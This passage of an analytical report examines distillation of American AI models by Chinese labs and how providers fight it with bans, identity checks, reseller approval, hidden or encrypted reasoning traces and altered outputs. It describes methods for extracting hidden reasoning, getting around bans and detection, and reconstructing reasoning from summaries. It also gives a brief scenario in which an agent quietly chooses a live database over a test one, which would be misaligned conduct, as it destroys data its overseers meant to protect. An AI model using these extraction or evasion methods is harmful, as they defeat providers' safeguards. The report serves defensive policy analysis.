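Lambert thinks the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A lab that has not yet built its own training process for a skill can get a "massive" boost from the best model's answers and catch up much faster. But he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training as a whole. He credits those labs with excellent reinforcement learning systems. He also expects that their chip shortage has made them good at distillation, because paying for API access lets them use someone else's computing power.

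Toner reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and benefit from it, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so closely. She thinks other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much. Chinese scientists make real advances, and American companies also lose secrets through hacking and insiders. Hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Training on stolen data like that might improve a rival's model in much the same way as distilling the finished model would.

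Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused foreign companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April memo. He said they could not replicate the American models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. But they could release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, he said, as ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reported. His view doesn't contradict the agencies, since a company could depend heavily on distillation and still end up with an inferior model.

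Lambert is less sure that the original model always stays ahead of the one distilled from it, since Claude Sonnet once outperformed its teacher model, Opus. He thinks a Chinese lab is unlikely to overtake the leading American labs this way, but he doesn't rule it out.

The timing of Chinese progress offers some further evidence. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about nine by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

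Most of that narrowing predates every campaign for which a provider has published numbers. Earlier distillation may have contributed, since the agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling from at least late 2024, and OpenAI has long suspected DeepSeek of using its models' outputs for R1. But the gap grew during 2025, when the agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling American models, so distillation wasn't enough to let them keep up. The later recovery fits the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Fable 5, but better engineering or more chips could also explain it. SCSP itself cautions that the narrowing gap can't show which of these was responsible.

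Chips matter. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released V4 much later than planned because it first tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek said V4 was about three to six months behind the best models. If distilled data could make up for a lack of computing power, the failed switch to Huawei's chips shouldn't have caused such a delay.

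Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions against the Chinese labs, acknowledged after the April memo that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The agencies' September advisory added accusations but very little evidence on this point. It is fair to conclude that distillation helps, perhaps a great deal with particular skills, but nothing the agencies have published supports calling it "core".

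### What a late ban can still save

Once a provider has sent an answer, it can't delete the distiller's copies or find out how many exist. After training, the student model keeps what it has learned even if the distiller deletes every file. CNAS and Just Security warn that other Chinese developers can then learn from the student without opening an account with an American provider. If the distiller publishes the student's weights, those developers don't need an account with the distiller either.

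A late ban can still prevent most of the loss if the campaign is growing quickly. If a distiller doubles its traffic every week, about half of what it has collected at any point came from the most recent week, and the total will double if the provider waits another week. The July campaign against OpenAI grew for more than three weeks before its peak, so stopping it on the 28th may have kept far more data from the operators than they had already taken.

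A ban can also keep a distiller away from the next model, if the provider closes the accounts in time and the distiller can't replace them. MiniMax's switch to the new Claude model suggests that answers from a new model are worth more than answers from an old one. Lambert explained why in February. Claude Opus 4.6 was then unusually good at agentic work, but he expected other models to become similarly good within a few months, which would give distillers plenty of alternatives. A ban just before a major release therefore shuts a lab out during the most valuable period, but several months later the lab may have little left to collect.

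Cutting off access to Claude does the most immediate damage when a lab relies on its scores for training, because the lab has to find another grader or pause training. The new grader may also score differently, so the student model could start learning different behavior partway through.

Discovering a campaign can also lead a provider to a weakness that others could exploit. OpenAI fixed the bug that had exposed its models' encrypted reasoning. Unlike a ban, such a fix protects against people whose accounts OpenAI hasn't found. OpenAI closed the accounts in July, but outside researchers reported a similar weakness in August, which suggests that the closures hadn't removed the problem.

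Finally, a provider can use its records of an old campaign to recognise the next one sooner. In the invented sequential test, each request from a distiller added 0.01 to the total. If studying the old prompts let the provider get five times as much evidence from each request, it would flag an account after about 184 requests instead of 920, as long as the distiller hadn't changed its prompts.

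## What bans and identity checks achieve, and what they cost customers

A provider that recognises a distiller's account can close that account alone or close every account it has linked to that one. Closing single accounts does little against an operator who has replacements ready, and it can even help the operator. If 30 accounts out of 100 close, the operator can compare them with the other 70, work out what the 30 had in common and change it. If all 100 close within the same hour, the operator has no open accounts left to compare. Closing all the linked accounts also removes some that the provider's detector would never have flagged individually. But customers can also lose their accounts because of what somebody else did.

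OpenAI now bans whole networks. It says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The July campaign involved about 15,000 users, so one large operation could account for all the accounts OpenAI acts against in a busy week.

The weekly figure is vague, since it could mean 3,000 accounts or 60,000. It also doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to distillers, how much data those distillers had already taken, or how many came back under new names.

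### Bans and replacements

According to 新智元, OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less data and make that data slower and more expensive to collect. A simple model shows how bans can do this. Suppose an operator opens r new accounts a day, each account lasts L days before the provider closes it, and each sends q requests a day. Once the operation is running steadily, r × L accounts are open at any time, and the operator collects r × L × q exchanges a day. If an account costs c, each exchange costs c/(L × q).

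The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each account costs $20 and sends 100 requests a day.

| | Accounts opened a day | Days each lasts | Exchanges a day | Cost per exchange | Spending a day | Bans a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bans | 200 | 10 | 200,000 | 2 cents | $4,000 | 1,400 |
| Fast bans | 200 | 1 | 20,000 | 20 cents | $4,000 | 1,400 |
| Fast bans, operator buys faster | 2,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 20 cents | $40,000 | 14,000 |

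When the provider closes accounts after one day instead of ten, the operator gets a tenth as much data for the same money. The operator can get back to 200,000 exchanges a day by opening accounts ten times as fast, but that costs $40,000 a day and requires its suppliers to find ten times as many phone numbers and payment cards.

The last column shows why a count of bans is hard to interpret. In a steady operation, the provider closes accounts as fast as the operator opens them, so the number of bans depends only on r. The first two operators each lose 1,400 accounts a week, although one collects ten times as much data as the other. The third loses ten times as many accounts as the first but collects the same amount of data. The summer increase in bans at OpenAI could therefore mean that its detection improved, that operators were opening more accounts to make up for shorter lifetimes, or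 that more people were distilling.

A more useful figure would be L × q, the number of exchanges an account yields before it closes. It is 1,000 in the first row and 100 in the second. The roughly 25,000 Alibaba accounts in Anthropic's June letter yielded about 1,150 exchanges each, close to the slow-ban case. At $20 per account, they would have cost $500,000, or 1.7 cents per exchange, though Alibaba's operators may have paid much more or much less.

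Whether a tenfold increase in cost and time matters depends on how much data the distiller wants. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure would take 80 days and $320,000 with slow bans, and 800 days and $3.2 million with fast ones, by which time the model providing the answers would be badly outdated. A set of 800,000 samples, the size DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, would take 40 days and $160,000 even with fast bans, which a large lab can easily afford. Collecting 1,000 examples, also with fast bans, would take little more than an hour and $200.

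An operator could also try to get more from each account by sending requests faster. This works if the provider takes a day to close an account regardless of how many requests it sends. But if the provider closes an account once its requests have provided enough evidence, as in a sequential test, speed makes no difference. An account that can send 920 suspicious requests before the provider closes it yields 920 exchanges, whether that takes ten days or an afternoon. At 200 new accounts a day, the operator would collect 184,000 exchanges a day in either case.

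In the model, accounts close one by one. If the provider instead closed all 2,000 of the first operator's accounts at once, and the operator could still open only 200 a day, it would need ten days to rebuild the network and would lose about a million exchanges, or five days' worth. If it had 2,000 spare accounts, it would lose hardly any exchanges and only about $20,000 of unused access. Qian found that suppliers can have a new proxy running within hours, so the second case may be closer to reality for the larger resellers.

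Many accounts also cost far less than $20. If an operator pays 50 cents for an account opened with free credits, fast bans raise the cost of an exchange only to half a cent. A provider facing such operators needs some way to make accounts more expensive.

### What identity checks add

Identity checks raise c, and faster bans multiply their effect. A check that adds $20 to the cost of each account adds 2 cents per exchange if accounts last ten days, but 20 cents if they last one day.

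Identity checks can make a ban last longer. A banned customer can return with a new email address if that is all the provider knows about them, but a provider that has checked their passport can refuse the same person next time. Someone running a network of fake accounts then has to find another person's identity to use, so how much the checks help depends on how easily the operator can borrow, rent or steal one.

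Phone verification is the weakest identity check. It shows only that someone could receive one text message at a number, and businesses sell that service. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, who tracked prices in this market until July 2025, found that verification with an American number cost about 26 cents on average. A distiller who pays $20 for an account would barely notice the extra cost. It is a stronger deterrent to people who open accounts for free credits worth only a few dollars.

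Payment cards are harder to get in bulk, and banks have usually checked the people who hold them. In early November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a card or device, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). If the limit were, say, four accounts per card, an operator with 2,000 accounts would need 500 cards. But some card companies let one customer create many virtual card numbers, and one of Alibaba's two account pools used virtual cards. Stolen cards also get around the limit, at least until their owners notice the charges.

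The next step is to ask for government identification. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a Verified Organization status for developers who wanted API access to some of its most advanced models. Somebody from the organisation had to submit a photo ID from a supported country, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator that opened 200 such accounts a day would need 18,000 people's IDs before it could reuse the first one. The ID requirement therefore limits r directly, however much the operator is willing to spend.

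But 18,000 people might be willing to rent out their identities. If each charged $10, the $20 account would cost $30, and an exchange under slow bans would cost 3 cents instead of 2. A rented identity is also very hard to catch, because the document is real, the face matches the photo, and the person has agreed to take part. An operator using a stolen identity may fail a check that requires a live picture of the owner's face. If the operator passes and the provider later bans the account, the victim may be unable to open their own.

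Business verification is more expensive to pass because it requires a registered company. Registering one also takes time and leaves a public record, so opening 200 a day is impractical. But an operator doesn't need that many if a company account comes with high usage limits. The documents also show only that the company exists and who its listed owners are. A front company can have valid papers, and Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service. To enforce its rule against companies with majority Chinese ownership, Anthropic has to find out who really controls a customer, which is slow when someone holds the shares on another person's behalf.

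Anthropic has tightened the separate checks for its discounted programmes. Requiring a university email address or proof of enrolment should stop an operator from inventing students, but a real student can still sell a login. 机器之心 listed student accounts among those that OpenAI closed most often in November, along with accounts registered in countries with cheaper subscriptions, such as Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt.

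All of these checks fail against a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, because the key's rightful owner has already passed them. According to *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic found that keys are most often stolen from legitimate customers who accidentally published them in code repositories, app packages or chatbots. The thief's requests then appear in Anthropic's records as the customer's.

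### Approval for resellers

Under usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI also requires companies to get prior review and approval to sell others direct access to its models. 日本時事新聞 notes that developers who only build a model into a feature of their own app are exempt. The policies also forbid anyone to use OpenAI's outputs to prepare, grade or filter training data for a replacement model, even on someone else's behalf, so a reseller that sold its customers' conversations to a lab couldn't defend itself by saying that it trained no models.

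Transfer stations are unlikely to apply for approval. Most of them already break the rules on regions and account sharing, so the new requirement mainly gives OpenAI one more reason to ban them. It changes more for intermediaries that operate openly, such as aggregators. OpenAI can make approval depend on how well they check their own customers, and an approved reseller could lose that approval if it lets a distiller through.

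The exemption for apps may be hard to apply. A tax program that uses GPT to explain a form is clearly an app, and a server that passes on any request is clearly a relay, but a chat app that adds a logo and forwards every message unchanged is harder to classify. A front company could also apply for approval with genuine papers, so the review depends on how well OpenAI investigates who is behind the applicant.

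Requiring approval also burdens honest resellers. A small company that offers customers a choice of models has to wait for permission from OpenAI, which competes with it for those customers. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in the decision, even if it never acts on that interest.

### The cost to other customers

On 7 and 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users, including subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan, reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) describes the accounts most affected as cheap foreign subscriptions, bulk registrations, accounts with shared cards or devices, and accounts used for resale or suspected distillation. Many other users said they had followed the rules and lost their accounts because OpenAI's systems had linked those accounts to banned ones. 机器之心 mentioned one user who said they had only used the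 free version to read academic papers.

These reports are hard to assess. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) called them unverified, and a reseller whose accounts were closed has a motive to pose as an ordinary subscriber. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made no announcement about the closures and given no total. Distillation may not have been the main reason for them. OpenAI's help centre lists several grounds for closing an account, including shared logins, unusual security activity and failure to complete an identity check.

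Still, a provider that closes accounts on this scale will inevitably make some mistakes. If OpenAI closed 20,000 accounts in a week and only 1% of the closures were mistakes, it would wrongly ban 200 customers. The real error rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI's November report on distillation gave no figure for wrongly closed accounts, or even for legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% covers refused requests, not closed accounts.

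Anthropic charges customers for requests that its safeguards block, and it listed this charge as a drawback. If the safeguards wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests, a company that sends 100,000 of them a month would pay for about 100 that got no useful answer.

A ban does more harm to an honest customer who is banned by mistake than to a distiller. The distiller keeps the answers it has already collected, but the customer may lose months of conversations, prompts and unfinished work stored in the account. Several people who lost access in November said their saved chats were gone too.

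A ban can cut a business off from a service that its own customers depend on. 新浪网 reports two earlier cases from 2026. In one, Anthropic cut off a company with three million users overnight, and in the other it closed more than 60 paid accounts at once. 新浪网 says Anthropic gave no specific explanation in either case. A provider that bans networks of accounts has to be particularly careful with companies, because a firm's employees legitimately share payment cards, internet addresses and working hours.

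Identity checks burden everyone who goes through them, the great majority of whom no provider suspects of anything. They connect a person's legal name to everything the person asks, which may deter a journalist with a confidential source or someone with an embarrassing illness from asking questions. Somebody also has to store the documents, which a breach can expose. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the government IDs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

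Strict checks also keep out people who lack the required documents or payment method, such as a student with no bank card in their own name. Limits on how many accounts can use one card or device can affect a parent who pays for the whole family or colleagues who share a computer. Organised distillers can pay to get around many of these obstacles, whereas a student who fails a check will probably give up. Providers can reduce the harm by asking for more proof of identity only as usage grows, so that someone who sends ten questions a day never has to show a passport. Distillers can keep each account below the threshold, but they then need many more accounts.

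### How an accused customer can respond

On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Claude. The user wrote that Anthropic had accused their firm of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. According to the post, the firm trained no models. The user suspected that the firm's regression tests had triggered the accusation, because they ran automatically every time it changed its AI settings.

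Nobody has confirmed the story. Cornelißen notes that the post's author did not publish Anthropic's message or write anything further in the discussion. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. The post's more than 450 points and nearly 100 direct replies suggest that many developers found the situation plausible. One developer said that Claude had flagged a harmless task involving tax forms as an attempt to extract its reasoning.

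If the story is true, the firm had a difficult job, because no document can prove that a company hasn't trained a model somewhere. It could offer indirect evidence instead. Cornelißen recommends that companies log what each batch of requests was for, use separate API keys for testing, and be ready to show their test code and its full change history. A test program that a firm wrote a year before the accusation and ran after every update would be fairly persuasive. A small firm that never kept such records couldn't create them in a day.

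Anthropic could have checked part of the firm's explanation by searching its logs for requests that repeated word for word after each update. Such repetition is normal in regression testing but rare in distillation, so the firm would need to explain further if every prompt was new.

Several people in the discussion suspected a leaked API key. In that case, Anthropic might have correctly detected distillation but blamed the wrong party, and the firm would find nothing suspicious in its own tests. The firm would still be in a weak position, because Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. The sensible first step is to compare the bill with the firm's own records and replace the keys, which would also cut off whoever stole one.

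A short deadline limits how many answers a real distiller can collect while it argues, but the provider can also cap the account's requests in the meantime. If Anthropic held a suspected account to 850 requests a day, the average at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, and allowed a week instead of a day, the account could collect at most about 5,100 extra exchanges. That is a tiny part of any large campaign, and the extra time would let an honest company find the right engineer and search its logs. The case for an immediate ban is much stronger when the provider has linked hundreds of accounts.

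A customer whose account is closed usually has to appeal to the company that closed it. After the November closures, OpenAI's support staff told users to appeal through the link in the ban email, or through a form or the help centre if they hadn't received one. 每经网 reported that the reply didn't explain the bans, so users had to contest them without knowing the reason. VPNLab's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), from a site that recommends VPN services, reports that several users had their appeals rejected within minutes. If so, probably nobody looked at the evidence. One person who lost an account said they belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists.

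Appeals sometimes succeed. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after they took software apart to see how it worked. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologised and said it had never prohibited such work. The ban was unrelated to distillation, but it shows that even a clear mistake can take more than a week to correct.

A careful appeal process probably wouldn't help distillers much. An operator that can open a new account for $20 has little reason to spend days defending an old one, especially if it has to explain what the account was for. If identity checks made accounts harder to replace, operators would have more reason to lie in an appeal, and honest customers who lost an account would find it harder to start again.

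## Making the outputs less useful for training

Bans and identity checks work only if a provider can tell distillers from other customers. A provider can also make the answers it sends to everybody less useful for training a rival's model, which affects a distiller's account from the first request, even if the provider never suspects it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July 2026 that technology could solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), and the July campaign against OpenAI's models peaked the next day.

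### Hiding the reasoning

Most of these defences protect reasoning traces. If a model works through three pages of algebra, the provider might withhold those pages and show the customer only a two-line summary of the approach, followed by the complete answer.

The customer's software often has to carry the full reasoning trace anyway, because many API applications resend the whole conversation with every request, and a model does better on long tasks when it gets its earlier reasoning back. The provider therefore encrypts the trace, and the software returns it unread. The blogger patrick (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked for Claude's reasoning in the logs on his own computer and found a 600-character signature but no text, and only Anthropic has the key.

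Distillers and outside researchers have nevertheless extracted hidden reasoning from both companies' models.

OpenAI now trains its models to refuse such attempts. 日本時事新聞 reports that the training material includes attacks that once succeeded, and that the models also learn to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks the customer's request, and another checks the response for leaked reasoning. Checking the response helps because distillers can word a request in endless ways, but the provider can compare each response with the hidden reasoning trace before sending it.

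The response check covers the values a model passes to tools as well as its visible answer. For example, an agent that searches a company's files sends the search tool a short phrase, and a model could put its private reasoning there instead. OpenAI scans these values before the customer's software receives them (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

Both companies also tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a page of developer documentation, describes two checks that began with Claude Fable 5.1. The API first checks whether the current model may read a reasoning trace. Fable 5.1, for example, can read traces from Claude Opus 5, but not the other way round. The API then checks whether anything before the trace has changed, including the instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages. If so,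 that trace and all later ones become invalid, and the API either drops them or rejects the request, whichever the customer chooses. GPT-6.2 discards any reasoning that follows an edited message, and OpenAI stops older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' reasoning.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that distillers harvest around 90 to 99% less data with its new defenses. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Some headlines, such as the one for Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (2026), gave only the upper figure. The range matters because a 90% reduction leaves distillers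 with ten times as much data as a 99% reduction.

Either could still leave a large number of reasoning traces. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September had yielded a trace, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million and a 99% cut about 1.5 million. The smaller figure is still nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

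Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured total falls whether a distiller gives up or finds a method that Anthropic's classifiers miss. The figure covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, so it wouldn't show whether distillers had moved to a cloud platform. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which at least suggests that it didn't get this result by refusing many ordinary questions.

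OpenAI measured something different. In its internal tests with six attacking models, the attackers changed their approach as they saw the responses, and had only the information that an outside customer would have. 日本時事新聞 gives their average success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier turn in the conversation | 54.0% | 0.2% |
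| From the current turn | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement, but both the model and its safeguards changed between the two columns, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has since begun applying some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model with and without them would help separate their effects. Reasoning from the current turn used to be harder to steal than reasoning from earlier turns, but it is now easier, possibly because the check for edited messages protects only reasoning from earlier turns.

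A success rate of 0.9% would still let some reasoning through. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, a distiller would need about 111,000 of them to get 1,000 traces, the number of examples used to train s1. At 22.9%, about 4,400 would have been enough. At their peak rate, Alibaba's accounts could have sent 111,000 requests in under an hour, though so many failures would give OpenAI plenty of evidence against the accounts. A single technique may also work nearly every time, even if the average success rate is low. OpenAI advises other developers to keep a record of successful attacks and repeat them whenever they update their defences, which would at least show whether an old weakness had returned.

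The missing false-positive rate matters here too. A model that refused every request would have a perfect score on this test.

### Whether a student can learn from summaries

Keeping traces secret is useful only if a student model learns less without them. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same model on records of an "Astra-class" teacher doing programming and defensive security work. One copy trained on the summaries customers can see, and the other on the full traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

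OpenAI tested the student models on two security benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The tests were run with different limits on token use, counted by a weighted measure. The larger limit below is about 520,000 tokens and the smaller is about 16,000.

| Test | Stage and budget | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
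|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, larger | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, larger | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, smaller | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, larger | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning, larger | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the larger budget, the full traces were better on both tests. They were worse on ExploitBench with the smaller budget, probably because a student that has learned to reason at length runs out of tokens before it finishes.

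OpenAI uses the experiment to argue for protecting exact traces, and the results support that. But reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the traces. It took the summary-trained student from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, far above the 13.3% that the other student had reached from full traces alone. After both had reinforcement learning, the summary-trained student scored 27% lower than the other on ExploitBench and 20% lower on SEC-bench Pro, a loss that a rival might accept.

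In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, from Oxford and Tübingen, found that the loss can disappear. They point out that earlier studies tested defences immediately after distillation, as if the distiller would then stop training. They trained small models on the same maths questions using distillation, reinforcement learning or both. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either.

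To explain why the combination works, they measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A student that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then reward the successful attempt and make similar ones more likely, but if the student never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. Distillation increased the number of problems the students could solve occasionally, and reinforcement learning made the students more reliable.

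The distilled material therefore doesn't have to be very good. In the main test of summaries, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A weak third model used the teacher's summaries and final answers to write plausible working that didn't need to match the original. Immediately after distillation, a student trained on this reconstructed working did worse than one trained on the teacher's full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder maths tests, and both beat a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation. The reconstruction sometimes hurt performance more on an easier test of school maths.

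The researchers got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which they also had full traces to compare. The study also included Gemini Flash 3.6, but without full traces the researchers could only infer that the method would work about as well. All three companies approved publication of the results.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's student apparently trained on the summaries as they were, whereas Javaheri and colleagues first reconstructed detailed working from them. OpenAI also tested long security tasks, where a summary may leave out more of what matters. The Oxford and Tübingen experiments covered only maths, and the students that received both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading Chinese lab's models. Hiding traces may therefore protect some skills much better than others, but testing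 this would require trying the reconstruction method on a large model doing security work.

The method also avoids everything that OpenAI's 0.2% figure measures. It needs only the summaries and answers that providers deliberately send to customers, so it would still work if nobody extracted another hidden trace. Providers could stop showing summaries, but they would still have to send answers with the detail that both customers and distillers need, such as all the steps of a proof that a mathematician asks for.

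Hiding reasoning does nothing to stop a lab from using Claude to grade its student's attempts, either, because the lab wants only the score.

### Altered answers

Another way to protect the text itself is to alter it so that a student learns the wrong things from it. Yash Savani and colleagues published a well-known version called antidistillation sampling in 2025. Normally, a model chooses each token according to a probability p(y). In a simplified form, antidistillation sampling replaces this with a probability proportional to

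p(y) × exp(λΔ(y))

where Δ(y) estimates how much training on token y would harm a student, and λ controls how strongly the provider favours harmful tokens. The provider estimates Δ with a model of its own that stands in for the student.

Suppose a model would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40% of the time. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "hence", the chance of "hence" rises to about 57%. A reader would hardly notice, but thousands of such choices are supposed to make the text bad training material. With a higher λ, the method also chooses words that are wrong.

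Javaheri and colleagues tested this at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 80 of 100 problems would solve 72, 56 and about 11. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions were almost as good as one trained on unaltered text. The strongest version did lasting damage, mainly because the teacher had become so bad. The researchers think even a 10% loss would be too much for a provider to impose on its customers.

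A provider could reduce that harm by altering answers only for accounts it suspects. But because of the base-rate problem, 91% of the accounts receiving altered answers in the earlier example of a million accounts would belong to honest customers. These customers would notice a failed request and could complain, but they may not notice a subtly worse answer. They might then put a bug into a product, or conclude from a fair evaluation that a competitor's model is better. Customers who learned that a provider did this might also wonder whether each bad answer they got had been altered.

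Distillers may be better than honest customers at noticing altered answers. The American agencies say distillers already check whether providers have tampered with the answers, and a distiller who finds any altered ones can throw them away. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats detectability as part of the problem of designing altered traces.

Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It is unclear how far this work has gone. *Security Deep Dive*, an analysis of the software behind Claude Code, describes a feature that alters the definitions of the tools a model can use, which would spoil any record a competitor made of the exchange. The analysis found the feature switched off in the public version, so it isn't evidence that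 Anthropic has given customers altered answers.

### The cost of protected outputs

Tying reasoning to an unchanged conversation breaks some ordinary software. A coding agent's conversation grows with every file it reads and every test it runs, and the developer pays to resend it all. Many developers therefore shorten old test results or replace early messages with a summary. Suppose an agent has taken 30 steps and the developer's software trims the output of step 5. The API would discard the reasoning from steps 6 to 30, and the model would have to work out again what it was doing.

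According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that this can raise costs, slow the model down and make its answers worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the end of a conversation without changing earlier parts, or shortening it with its own compression feature, which keeps the reasoning that follows. This is reasonable for new software, but a developer with an existing product has to rebuild part of it and may come to depend more on OpenAI. By default, Anthropic enforces its check for changed conversations only on accounts created since 31 August 2026, presumably to avoid breaking existing customers' products.

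When a request is blocked, an agent's user may lose more from the interruption than from Anthropic's charge for the request. If 0.1% of requests failed at random, a 200-request task would have about an 18% chance of being interrupted at least once. A well-designed agent might rephrase the request and carry on, but another might stop halfway through moving a company's files.

The most serious objection, made by O’Shei, is that customers who monitor their agents pay for the reasoning and need it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Suppose a company tells an agent to clean up a test database. The full trace might show that the agent couldn't find the test database and had decided to use the live one, while the summary might include only the claim that it had identified the right table. A person reading the full trace could stop the agent before it deleted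 anything.

The provider can monitor the full trace itself, but it doesn't know which of the customer's databases is live. Customers can record the agent's actions, which are better evidence of what it did, but they may see the record only after the damage is done. Reasoning traces don't always accurately show what drives a model's behaviour, as O’Shei accepts, but losing even an imperfect warning matters, particularly to a company that has promised its own clients a full record of an agent's decisions. patrick found that Anthropic makes full reasoning available under an enterprise agreement, which helps large companies but not a programmer working alone.

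Summaries can keep memorised passwords and API keys from appearing in a model's visible reasoning, a benefit unrelated to distillation.

### Looking at requests together

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defence that treats each response separately can stop distillation. They make an exception for restrictions on a particular subject, such as the cyber safeguards that spoiled Zhipu's attempt to distil Claude Fable. Most customers never ask how to exploit a browser, so refusing to answer affects few of them. A provider could hardly refuse questions about programming or maths.

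For everything else, the proposed defences judge a batch of related requests together and act before the distiller has finished. A mathematician could get a complete proof, but if a group of accounts asked for 50,000 proofs, the provider would start withholding answers or slowing the group down. This could also catch labs that use a model as a grader, and attackers who send huge numbers of slightly different prompts to find one that gets past a model's safety rules.

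The researchers don't offer a working system, and they think providers' existing checks on groups of requests mostly detect campaigns after the fact. A distiller can spread the 50,000 proofs over thousands of accounts, so the provider has to work out which requests belong together while they are still arriving. A batch defence therefore requires at least some knowledge of who the customer is, which protecting the outputs was supposed to make unnecessary.

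## What one company cannot see, and sharing between companies

A provider that judges requests in batches can include only the requests it receives. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse both DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agencies say the Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers and platforms, both to keep any single one from detecting it and to get the best features of each model. A lab may therefore split its requests even when it isn't trying to hide them.

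### One campaign at three providers

In the sequential test described earlier, each request from a distiller added about 0.01 to a running score. Suppose three providers each run this test on 1,000 groups of linked accounts. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about one in 10,000, each sets its threshold at 16.1, which is 9.2 plus log(1,000). A distiller then sends 800 requests to each provider. Its score averages 8 at each, so usually none raises an alarm. If the providers added their scores, the total would average 24. It would typically cross the threshold after about 1,600 requests, or about 540 per provider.

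But the providers have to know which scores to add. There are a billion ways to combine one group from each provider, and testing them all would raise the threshold to 29.9, which this distiller would probably not reach. A payment card or server address that appears in all three providers' records would show which groups belong together. To find such a match, the providers need to share details that help identify customers, which are among the hardest to share legally.

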